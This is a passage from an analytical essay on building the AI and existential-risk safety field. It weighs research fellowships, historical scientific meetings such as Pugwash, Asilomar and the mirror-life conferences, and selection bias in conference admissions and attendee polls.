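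Kidd rejected a reader's suggestion to draw lots among the strongest applicants, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they supervise. He also thought 6 to 18 months was too long to wait for results when advanced AI might be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her own proposal used past applicants, so no mentor would have to take anyone new. According to Kidd, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has evaluated MATS in detail several times but has not published the results. ML4Good published its own assessment after the audit and said it aimed to include a comparison for its next cohort.

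### Enough jobs, enough supervisors?

Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will complete research programmes in AI safety in 2026. Some will be taking their second or third fellowship, but the number is still large for a field that BlueDot estimates at a few thousand people. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, grant-makers and people who can run organisations, and junior researchers are a poor substitute for them.

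MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. AI tools were making this worse by raising the standard of work employers expected from people. These interviews are stronger evidence of a shortage of openings than of applicants, though they cannot show how many jobs went unfilled.

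Supervisors may run out before jobs do. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. At that ratio across all programmes, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need about 1,700 to 2,100 mentor places a year. One person can supervise in more than one cohort, but supervising leaves senior researchers less time for their own work. Kidd says that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. ERA's organisers expected speakers to have less time for each fellowship as the number of fellowships grew.

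Fellowships can also create jobs. MATS says that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. One alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. But new organisations also need money and experienced managers, so they may compete for the same scarce people.

Training also helps employers decide whom to hire. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, reports in CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship* that most researchers it hired over four years had been its fellows. A small organisation is less likely to make an expensive hiring mistake after working with someone for a summer. But if employers come to expect a fellowship, applicants who narrowly missed a place will struggle to find jobs even if they are just as able. Comparing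 fellows with these applicants will then show a large effect on careers even if the field has not grown.

Thomas-Walters suggests finding out whether the field is short of people or of openings by measuring how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them, and by asking managers why a search failed. If junior posts fill within weeks while searches for research leads fail, another thousand fellowship places would mostly increase the number of people competing for junior posts.

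## Have meetings changed what researchers work on?

Fellowships add people to a field, but a meeting of established researchers could have a larger effect, because a professor who changes subject brings a laboratory, several students and years of grant money with her. The study of the cancelled political science meeting found that conferences influence academics' choice of co-authors, but it did not test whether they influence the choice of topic. People who believe they do usually cite a famous meeting and credit it with what happened in the years that followed.

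Such a claim is more convincing if it passes three tests:

- **Marginality:** few researchers took the topic seriously before the meeting. If many already did, the meeting may only have gathered them in one room.
- **Commitment:** the meeting produced something binding or funded, such as a rule or a grant programme. People can sign a statement and carry on as before.
- **Dependence:** later work follows from the meeting and not from events already under way.

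Whether a decision depended on a meeting is the hardest thing to establish, because historians cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without that meeting. They have to rely on dates and documents, which can show whether the important decisions came before the meeting and whether the same people had another way to reach them.

### Pugwash and the arms-control treaties

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs to that manifesto. Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, started the conferences in 1957. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including seven from the United States and three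 from the Soviet Union, met that July in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton lent them his house and paid the bills.

Nuclear danger was not a marginal topic by then. Scientists from the bomb project had founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1953 its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the magazine's experts think the world is to destruction, stood at two minutes to midnight. Private technical discussion between Soviet and Western scientists was much rarer, although a physicist in Moscow could read what Americans wrote about fallout. Pugwash therefore passes the marginality test only if its topic was joint work on arms control rather than nuclear danger in general.

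The 1957 meeting fails the commitment test. The scientists came as individuals, so they could not bind any government. They issued a statement and set up a committee to organise further meetings. Any effect on policy had to come through participants who advised their governments.

Historians still dispute how far that happened. Negotiators of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water had struggled for years with underground tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations as a partial substitute. Three months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President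 Kennedy three such stations along with two or three inspections a year.

That is the clearest example of a Pugwash idea appearing in an official negotiating position. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides failed to agree on them. The treaty they signed left underground tests legal, so it needed no stations. There were also other routes to a treaty. Official experts from both sides had worked on detection in Geneva in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement.

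The 1972 treaty limiting defences against missiles is better evidence of Pugwash's influence. From 1964, American scientists argued at its meetings and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that such defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Many Soviet officials thought this argument perverse. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when the American defence secretary presented it to him in person in June 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between scientists helped to change Soviet policy, because the state was so centralised that a scientist who could reach its leaders could have a large influence.

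Soviet scientists attended with the Communist Party's approval, and the leadership may have adopted their arguments only when it had other reasons to. It had such a reason by 1969, when the American Senate approved a missile defence system by a single vote and a treaty offered a way to limit it. The scientists may still have supplied the reasoning for a policy that the American programme made attractive. Pugwash would then have contributed to the treaty, but this would not show that the treaty depended on it. The Nobel committee gave the 1995 peace prize to Rotblat and the conferences for their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms", which does not establish whether the treaty depended on those efforts.

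The first meeting mattered mainly because others followed. The idea of automatic stations came five years and nine conferences later, and Soviet policy on missile defence took even longer to change. A survey of the 22 participants six months after the first meeting would have shown almost no effect.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. The rules came five years later, and the conference at Asilomar was only one of the steps that led to them:

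1. In June 1973 biologists at a research conference in New Hampshire asked its two chairs to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazard. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee.
2. In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*. It asked biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.
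3. In October 1974 NIH set up the advisory committee.
4. From 24 to 27 February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For riskier work, these included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.
5. NIH's committee held its first meeting the day after the conference closed.
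6. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. They still prohibited some of the most dangerous experiments.

Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes the Asilomar statement as the blueprint for the recombinant DNA guidelines. The statement also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use.

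Asilomar passes the commitment test, since a university laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although many followed them voluntarily. Asilomar's marginality is a little less clear because, although few people outside molecular biology had thought about the hazard, specialists had been discussing it for more than three years.

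The dates also limit how much can be credited to the conference itself. The pause came from the 1974 letter, and NIH had appointed its committee four months before the Asilomar conference. NIH would probably have written rules anyway. The conference ended the pause, and it plausibly added a scheme that the people who had to follow it had helped design and that all but a handful of them had voted for. Asilomar changed how most participants did their experiments, but they still chose which experiments to do.

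Critics have objected to that narrowness ever since. Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering, quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who complained in 1975 that the meeting's participants had given no explicit thought to the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who described the focus as "on the means, not the ends". Both sites are partisan, but Sinsheimer and Weiner were well placed to judge the meeting.

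The organisers also left out biological weapons. Governments had signed a convention against them in 1972, and according to Rice University, many people regarded the problem as largely solved. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time.

Journalists attended the meeting on condition that they published nothing until it ended, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories. In July 1976, weeks after the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel then recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. Consulting the public delayed the research but didn't end it, which weakens the case for leaving the public out. But the participants might not have reached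 any agreement in four days if they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings.

### Puerto Rico's grants and Asilomar's principles

The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited academics, company researchers and people who had warned about advanced AI for years. Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it.

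The letter came with a list of research priorities. Some concerned the effects of AI on jobs, law and ethics. The technical ones fell under four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (checking that a system that meets its specification won't still behave badly), security against attack, and control (being able to correct a system once it is running). A computer scientist who already worked on proving software correct could see from these headings how her methods applied.

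On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended, announced a $10 million gift for such research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million of that because Musk's money for the round would not cover all the good proposals.

Two years later, from 5 to 8 January 2017, the institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Participants drafted principles, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One was that teams should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety to get ahead. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution.

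The same organisers ran both meetings and invited some of the same people, which makes the two useful to compare. After Puerto Rico, 37 teams had to spend money on a subject they had described in advance, whereas someone who signed the Asilomar principles could return to the same work as before. The principle against cutting corners did not end the race between AI companies, which the 2024 workshop on catastrophic AI risk took as its starting point. The principles may have influenced later codes of AI ethics, but it is hard to find a research project that would not have existed without them.

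The comparison still leaves it unclear how much Puerto Rico changed. Advanced AI was a marginal concern among academic AI researchers in early 2015, but interest was growing. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared the previous July, and Musk had already warned about AI in public, so he might have given the money without a conference. The largest grant, of $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre proposed by Bostrom, who had been working on the subject for more than a decade. The meeting probably had more influence on researchers who were new to the subject, by showing them that respected colleagues took it seriously. The nearly 300 grant applications may reflect that influence, or academics may have applied only because money was available.

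An evaluator could use the applications to compare the 37 winners with the teams that narrowly missed a grant, as Thomas-Walters proposes for fellowships. That would measure the effect of the money, which can be attributed to the meeting only if Musk would otherwise have kept the money or spent it elsewhere.

### A return to Asilomar

The historian of science Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy held an anniversary meeting at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025. It drew 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, compared with about 150 at the original, according to ISAAA AfriCenter, an African biotechnology organisation. The new programme was also much wider, covering biological weapons, the use of AI in biology, synthetic cells, and engineered organisms released outside the laboratory. Rice University reports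 that farmers already use engineered or modified nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres in the United States, so rules written for sealed laboratories no longer cover everything biologists do.

The participants spent three months drafting and revising short texts called entreaties, rather than trying to agree on one statement. Of these entreaties, 27 won enough support for publication. One condemns biological weapons, the subject the 1975 organisers had left out. Another proposes levels of access to biological data, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

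Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that an entreaty needed 30 named authors or endorsers, about a tenth of those who attended, whereas the 2017 principles needed the support of nine in ten participants. The low threshold let people publish views that would have failed a vote of all participants, so a funder cannot assume that biologists in general agree with an entreaty.

Participants discussed an example of a safeguard that depended on goodwill. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data so that nobody could use the model to design one. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the viral data back and released the altered model online, which a text asking developers to be careful would not have prevented.

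GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which campaigners, scientists and academics objected to the meeting. They challenged the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals it might produce and did not want scientists to regulate themselves. The meeting's entreaties have no legal force, but a government could adopt one without asking who attended.

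### Mirror life

One of the 27 entreaties was about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems, the viruses that kill bacteria, and most antibiotics work by fitting the shape of a molecule, and a mirror molecule may not fit. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by co-hosts of a 2026 meeting on the subject, explains that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. But if predators and immune systems failed to stop it, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The article adds that much of this is extrapolation,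 and that nobody could confirm some of it without building the organism.

The risk from mirror organisms received little attention for decades. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Funders still treated them as an interesting challenge. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

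The change began well before the conferences. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that in 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, including work on mirror life. According to Zimmer (2024), Esvelt came to take the risk seriously as mirror cells became more feasible, and he raised it with Open Philanthropy's biosecurity experts. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

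Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of those attracted by the idea. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, which reposts a press report, she said that the findings had led virtually everyone in the small group interested in making mirror cells to agree not to make them. She was close to the work, but she had also helped issue the warning. If she is right, this is the clearest change of research plans in any of the five cases, and she attributes it to the analysis, not to a conference.

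The conferences were part of the plan for publicising that warning. When the article appeared, JCVI, an American genomics institute, announced that some of the article's authors were planning events in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant for a series of scientist-led discussions. The Paris meeting took place at the Institut Pasteur on 12 and 13 June 2025 (*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life*, 2025), and nearly 100 people attended. The institute quotes Margaret Buckingham, the chair of its ethics committee, as saying that research to create mirror life should not be pursued.

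Mirror life came up again that September in Manchester, where policymakers were due to join scientists and engineers at a conference on synthetic life, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025). *A new social compact to grapple with "mirror life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes another gathering, in a conference room near the US Capitol. The Singapore meeting took place a year late, on 28 and 29 September 2026.

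By then several institutions had responded, with very different degrees of force.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Participants in the Asilomar anniversary meeting | Opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk | Nobody |
| October 2025 | UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse | No ban |
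| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy | Announced that it would not fund work towards mirror organisms | Those it funds |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for a global forum to develop rules | Nobody |
| July 2026 | The US government | Prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Researchers who use federal money |

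Renaissance Philanthropy announced its refusal on 18 November 2025. Ireland reports that several American funders have ruled out research aimed at creating mirror life or asked the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it.

The American rule is the strongest commitment, and it has little visible connection with the conferences. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, says the government issued the policy under Executive Order 14292, which NIH was already carrying out on 7 May 2025, five weeks before the Paris meeting. The order dealt with dangerous gain-of-function research, work that could make a biological agent more harmful. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the American health department's preparedness office, mentions mirror organisms in a one-sentence footnote to that category.

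Officials may have added the footnote because of the 2024 article, the meetings, private briefings or all of these. The policy would have existed anyway, so at most the meetings helped to extend it to one more kind of organism. That could still be valuable, since it is much easier to persuade officials to add a sentence to a policy they are already writing than to persuade a government to start one.

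The rule also shares a weakness with the 1976 guidelines, in that it does not ban privately funded work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out this gap and says that stopping all such research would take further legislation. No binding international prohibition exists either.

Its immediate effect on laboratories is probably small. The scientists behind the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirms that nobody had created mirror life by November 2026. A rule against making one can still be worthwhile. RAND, an American policy institute, bases its *Mirror Life* research programme on the view that containment would be impossible once a viable mirror organism existed and knowledge of how to make it had spread. Ireland gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years before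 scientists could create one, so governments are acting unusually early.

A stricter rule would affect current research, and scientists disagree about what it should prohibit. The dispute often centres on the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It could make long-lasting drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Speakers at a National Academies workshop said, among other things, that creating a mirror ribosome might be a line scientists should not cross, and that it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, opposes making mirror ribosomes, but told Ireland he could accept it if nobody ever put one into a cell.

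The meetings have so far produced agreement about a goal researchers had already given up, but not about the work they still do. Fady hopes to narrow the disagreement with experiments that do not bring anyone closer to building a mirror bacterium, such as testing whether immune systems would fail to detect one. If laboratories run these experiments, the debate will also have started some research.

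### Five famous meetings out of how many?

| Meeting | Marginal topic? | Binding or funded result? | Did later work depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, 1957 | No, but joint East-West work on it was rare | No | Disputed, and only through later meetings |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Largely | Yes, NIH's rules | In part; NIH had already appointed its committee |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Yes, in academic AI research | Yes, about $7 million in grants | In part; the donor was already worried |
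| Asilomar, 2017 | Less so than in 2015 | No | Little sign of it |
| Asilomar anniversary and mirror-life meetings, 2025 | Mirror life was, until December 2024 | Yes, from funders, though the link to the meetings is uncertain | Mostly on the earlier analysis |

None of the five meetings cleanly passes every test. In the three that produced a binding or funded result, an organisation that already controlled funding was ready to act, and someone had done much of the thinking beforehand. Berg's committee published its letter seven months before Asilomar, and the scientists worried about mirror life published a 299-page report before the Paris meeting.

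In both biological cases, some of the people who raised the alarm would otherwise have done the dangerous experiments themselves. Biologists had good reason to listen to them, because they were giving up work they wanted to do, which is much more than a campaigner gives up by asking others to stop.

Pugwash had no grants to offer, but it met repeatedly and its participants could talk to their governments. Both advantages took years to have any effect. A conference that meets once and has no funder cannot gain influence through either grants or repeated meetings, however good the discussion.

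But these patterns may be misleading, because people remember the five meetings for what came after them. Few remember the philosopher John Somerville's International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which Beard and Torres date to 1983, although its members worried about the same weapons as the scientists at Pugwash. The 1992 warning about mirror organisms also did not stop funders from funding work on them. Failed efforts like these may share the features that the successful meetings have in common.

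Suppose, for illustration, that there were 205 meetings on catastrophic technologies, of which these five became famous and 200 did not. Three of the five had a funder ready to act. Whether that helped depends entirely on the other 200:

| Forgotten meetings with a funder ready | Chance of fame with a funder | Chance of fame without one |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 3 in 83 (3.6%) | 2 in 122 (1.6%) |
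| 120 of 200 | 3 in 123 (2.4%) | 2 in 82 (2.4%) |
| 160 of 200 | 3 in 163 (1.8%) | 2 in 42 (4.8%) |

The same five cases are therefore compatible with a funder making success more likely, making no difference or even making it less likely. It would be odd if funding made success less likely, and the way NIH enforced its rules is evidence that funding helps. But counting famous meetings adds nothing to that evidence, which comes from knowing how the rules worked.

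Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, recommend learning from past failures as well as successes. For meetings, that would mean choosing which ones to study before anyone knows their results. A historian could take every meeting on catastrophic risk held in 2023, including Stanford's conference on interacting risks and a workshop on pluralism in the field, and check in 2033 whether grants, rules or changes in research topics followed.

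A smaller sample already exists in the 27 entreaties from the Asilomar anniversary meeting. All were produced under the same rules, so an evaluator could track which of them funders or governments adopt. The entreaty on mirror life had a technical report, a dedicated fund and a series of conferences behind it. If entreaties without such support do just as well, the meeting probably deserves more credit than the dates for mirror life suggest.

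## Who is admitted, and what does the selection leave out?

The 1975 Asilomar conference would probably have had a different agenda if its organisers had invited fewer molecular biologists. Guest lists may matter even more at meetings on existential risk, because the evidence is so thin that researchers rely heavily on one another's judgement.

### How people get in

The Centre for Effective Altruism chooses every guest at the Summit on Existential Security, a residential meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The announcement, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, gives an expected attendance of about 160, a tenth the size of an EA Global. Cambridge, by contrast, sold tickets for its 2024 conference until they ran out. Anyone could sign up for Stanford's 2023 conference, but the organisers gave some preference for in-person places to people who had worked on several kinds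 of risk.

Personal networks matter even for open events, since people often hear about them from friends, but they matter most when attendance is by invitation. The organisers of the 2023 summit asked roughly 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known in other parts of the community. This widened the guest list, but only to people whom the recommenders already knew.

According to *EA Global admissions bar*, one member of staff reads each application to EA Global, and one or two colleagues look at borderline cases. They consider whether the applicant understands the core ideas of effective altruism and whether attending would help her, or people she meets, do useful work. Staff may turn down someone who says she plans to start an AI safety organisation but gives no details or relevant experience, or someone whose main aim is to discuss ideas with like-minded people. Since 2024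 staff have asked for less knowledge of the movement from people with long professional experience, because they want more of them to come.

The centre approved 84% of 3,460 applications in 2024, compared with 76% of 5,988 in 2022. The number approved still fell, from about 4,550 to 2,920, because there were 42% fewer applications. The staff suspect that a reputation for exclusivity puts off people they would accept. One reader had been spending three hours or more on the application form, which has three short questions.

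Cost may keep out about as many people as the reviewers do. The centre rejected roughly 540 applications in 2024. That year, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they could not afford to attend. The centre also refused travel support to 360 people who then did not come to the Bay Area or London conferences. Some of those 360 may have had other reasons for not coming, and the two groups may overlap.

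### What organisers publish about attendees

Women and non-binary people were 35% of applicants to the 2022 EA Global conferences and 33% of registered attendees, according to figures published by the organiser, the Centre for Effective Altruism. People of colour, among whom the centre counted white Hispanic people, were 38% of applicants but 33% of attendees. These percentages imply that applicants of colour were about a fifth less likely than others to end up registered.

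Reviewers did not see applicants' ethnicity, but they did see names and countries of residence. The centre's best guess was that applicants of colour were newer to the movement, and it was still investigating. Travel costs could also explain part of the gap, because someone who is admitted but cannot pay for the flight may not register.

The staff manage the balance of speakers much more actively than the balance of attendees. They consult an advisory board of 36 people, approach members of underrepresented groups early, and track gender, race and subject in a spreadsheet as replies come in. In 2022, 43% of speakers and hosts were women or non-binary, well above their share of the audience, but only 28% were people of colour.

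The 2022 breakdown does not cover age, seniority, discipline or earlier involvement in the movement, though registration figures from about 2020 and 2021 cover some of this. Between 83% and 96% of attendees at the centre's events were aged 18 to 35. At one 2021 conference, 46% of survey respondents had not engaged seriously with effective altruism before 2018, whereas EAGxAustralia's attendees were, on average, already regulars at the movement's events.

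Neither Cambridge nor Stanford appears to have published a comparable breakdown of its audience. The largest gap is in data on attendees' disciplines. Organisers of conferences meant to bring disciplines together do not report how many physicians, historians or engineers came.

Organisers of closed meetings vary in how much they disclose about who attends. Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government published a list of confirmed organisations (UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The list included both the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against present harms from AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The organisers of a 2024 meeting for leaders in effective altruism let guests keep their names off the published list. In the comments on *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), Guy Raveh called this the wrong choice. Neel Nanda replied that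 some of those guests might not have come if the organisers had insisted on naming them.

### The case for selecting

The Centre for Effective Altruism's main argument for selecting attendees is that they are most of what a conference offers. In *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, the centre tells applicants that selection makes a "curated networking experience" possible. Two people who both know the basic arguments about engineered pandemics can spend a half-hour meeting on a research plan, whereas a beginner would spend most of it catching up. Everybody also wants to meet senior professionals, who can offer jobs and advice, and the centre worries that they may stop coming if too many of their conversations are unproductive.

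Each place at EA Global cost the centre about $1,600 in 2024. Reviewers also use the application process to keep out people who have caused trouble at earlier events.

A reader asked why the centre does not admit everyone, since it already accepts 84% of applicants. If the 16 it rejects out of every 100 also came and were no use to anyone, the share of chance meetings with a suitable person would fall by 16%, which many attendees would hardly notice. The staff replied that admitting everyone would attract many more unsuitable applicants. If 48 came instead of 16, they would make up 36% of attendees. Nobody knows how many would come, but the centre could find out by opening one conference to everyone.

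Limited places are a weaker reason for selective admission to EA Global than they were. In *A reflection on EA Global London 2025*, the organisers report that their largest conference also had the lowest net cost per head and the best score for how likely attendees were to recommend it. They say they achieved this "without lowering the admissions bar", so the result shows that a conference can grow without getting worse, but not that it could stop selecting attendees.

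Places at a residential summit are scarce because the sessions depend on small groups. The organisers of the 2023 summit noted that the people who gained most from similar past events were often those with the fewest ties to the core of the community. If so, inviting the best-known people gives many of the places to those who need them least. The organisers might still want well-known people there for what they can offer the others.

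Rejection also does harm that organisers do not see on the day. *My personal story of rejection from EA Global* is by someone who had followed the movement's principles since 2010 and felt pushed out of the community after several refusals. *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* explains that the centre's programmes exist to improve the world, not to serve the community for its own sake, so some committed people will be disappointed. That policy is coherent, but the centre should also count the future work that the movement loses when someone leaves after a refusal.

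### When the guests already agree

EA Global's staff accept applicants who disagree with the movement's consensus if they explain why. An applicant can write that effective altruists don't usually prioritise her cause and argue that they should. She is more likely to be rejected if she assumes that her cause obviously fits. The staff are testing applicants' knowledge of the movement's ideas, but this can also select for belief, because people who read the arguments and reject them rarely go on to study them closely or apply to the movement's conferences.

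The way organisers select guests can produce agreement at a conference without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 40% of the people working on a risk want to spend more on a particular response, and organisers are twice as likely to invite someone who holds this view as someone who doesn't. Supporters will make up 57% of the guests. If those guests recommend candidates for the following year with the same mix of views, and the organisers keep the same preference, the share rises to 73%. A poll at either meeting would find a majority for spending more on the response, although most people in the field do not support it.

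Critics made a similar complaint about a poll in February 2026. The organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security surveyed the people they had invited, and 59 agreed to have their answers included in the results. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs was 2033. Of the 59, 43 said the field should direct more effort to AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. Respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger of AI systems taking power themselves.

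The published summary of the poll described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views, then given them a reading list in which prominent holders of those views argued for more work on AI-enabled takeover. The poll then appeared to show that the field's leaders agreed. He guessed that those views represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

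The organiser who replied accepted that the guests shared an outlook, which he thought fair for an event on existential risk, but he disputed how much the reading had mattered. He said the organisers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, which heavily favoured memos about the dangers of AI that does what its owners want. He also thought many people had answered before reading anything, though he did not have the full data.

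His answer deals with the reading list better than with the invitations. The guests' votes cannot show that the memos reflected the wider field, because the selection of those guests was itself in dispute. Another critic pointed out that more than one cluster cares about existential risk. He listed five other groups that do, including academic AI researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and suggested asking whether each group's sharpest critics of the consensus had been invited. He guessed that the summit would do moderately well on that test. One attendee thought that two or three of the five were decently represented.

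Estimates of the risk in the summit poll ranged from 5% to 95%, so the organisers had not invited only people who agreed on its size. But this range reveals little about the views of people who were not there. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of answers for the date of full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. In the summit poll, the middle half of answers about timing ran from 2031 to 2036. The two surveys asked different questions more than two years apart, so selection does not explain the whole gap. It may explain part of it, because people who think advanced AI is distant have less reason to work on its dangers and become leaders in AI safety.

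### Cremer and Kemp on who does the research

The best-known version of this complaint concerns the whole field and not just one guest list. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote from inside it, since Carla Zoe Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER. They later published the paper as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). As far as it concerns who does the research, their argument has five premises:

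1. Deciding what counts as an existential catastrophe requires a view about which futures are good. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as one.
2. The field's most influential view of a good future is one that few people hold. Cremer and Kemp call it the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will transform human nature, the belief that the best future contains the most total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.
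3. The researchers are a small and unrepresentative group. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels. They also advise governments, so their mistakes could harm people who had no say.
4. A group whose members think in different ways judges hard questions more accurately than a group of individually better but similar thinkers. Here they rely on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and on the political theorist Hélène Landemore's extension of it to democracy.
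5. More varied researchers would therefore make better predictions, and would be less likely to recommend dangerous remedies such as worldwide surveillance.

They conclude that the field should bring in people with different values and beliefs, and that ordinary citizens should deliberate on its recommendations before governments adopt them.

The first premise is hard to deny for anything short of extinction. The second is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They admit that nobody has asked the world's population about the far future, and that an unpopular view may be correct. People with quite different values can agree that a nuclear war would be terrible, so the researchers' values matter most for questions such as whether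 to slow a technology that is both promising and dangerous.

Much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 15%, and two forecasters with the same training both say 25%. If someone who says 3% replaces one of them, the average falls to 14%, which is closer to the truth, even though the newcomer's estimate is less accurate than the one it replaced. But if the newcomer says 40%, the average gets worse. Variety helps when some people guess too high and others too low, and an organiser who does not know the answer cannot be sure that they will.

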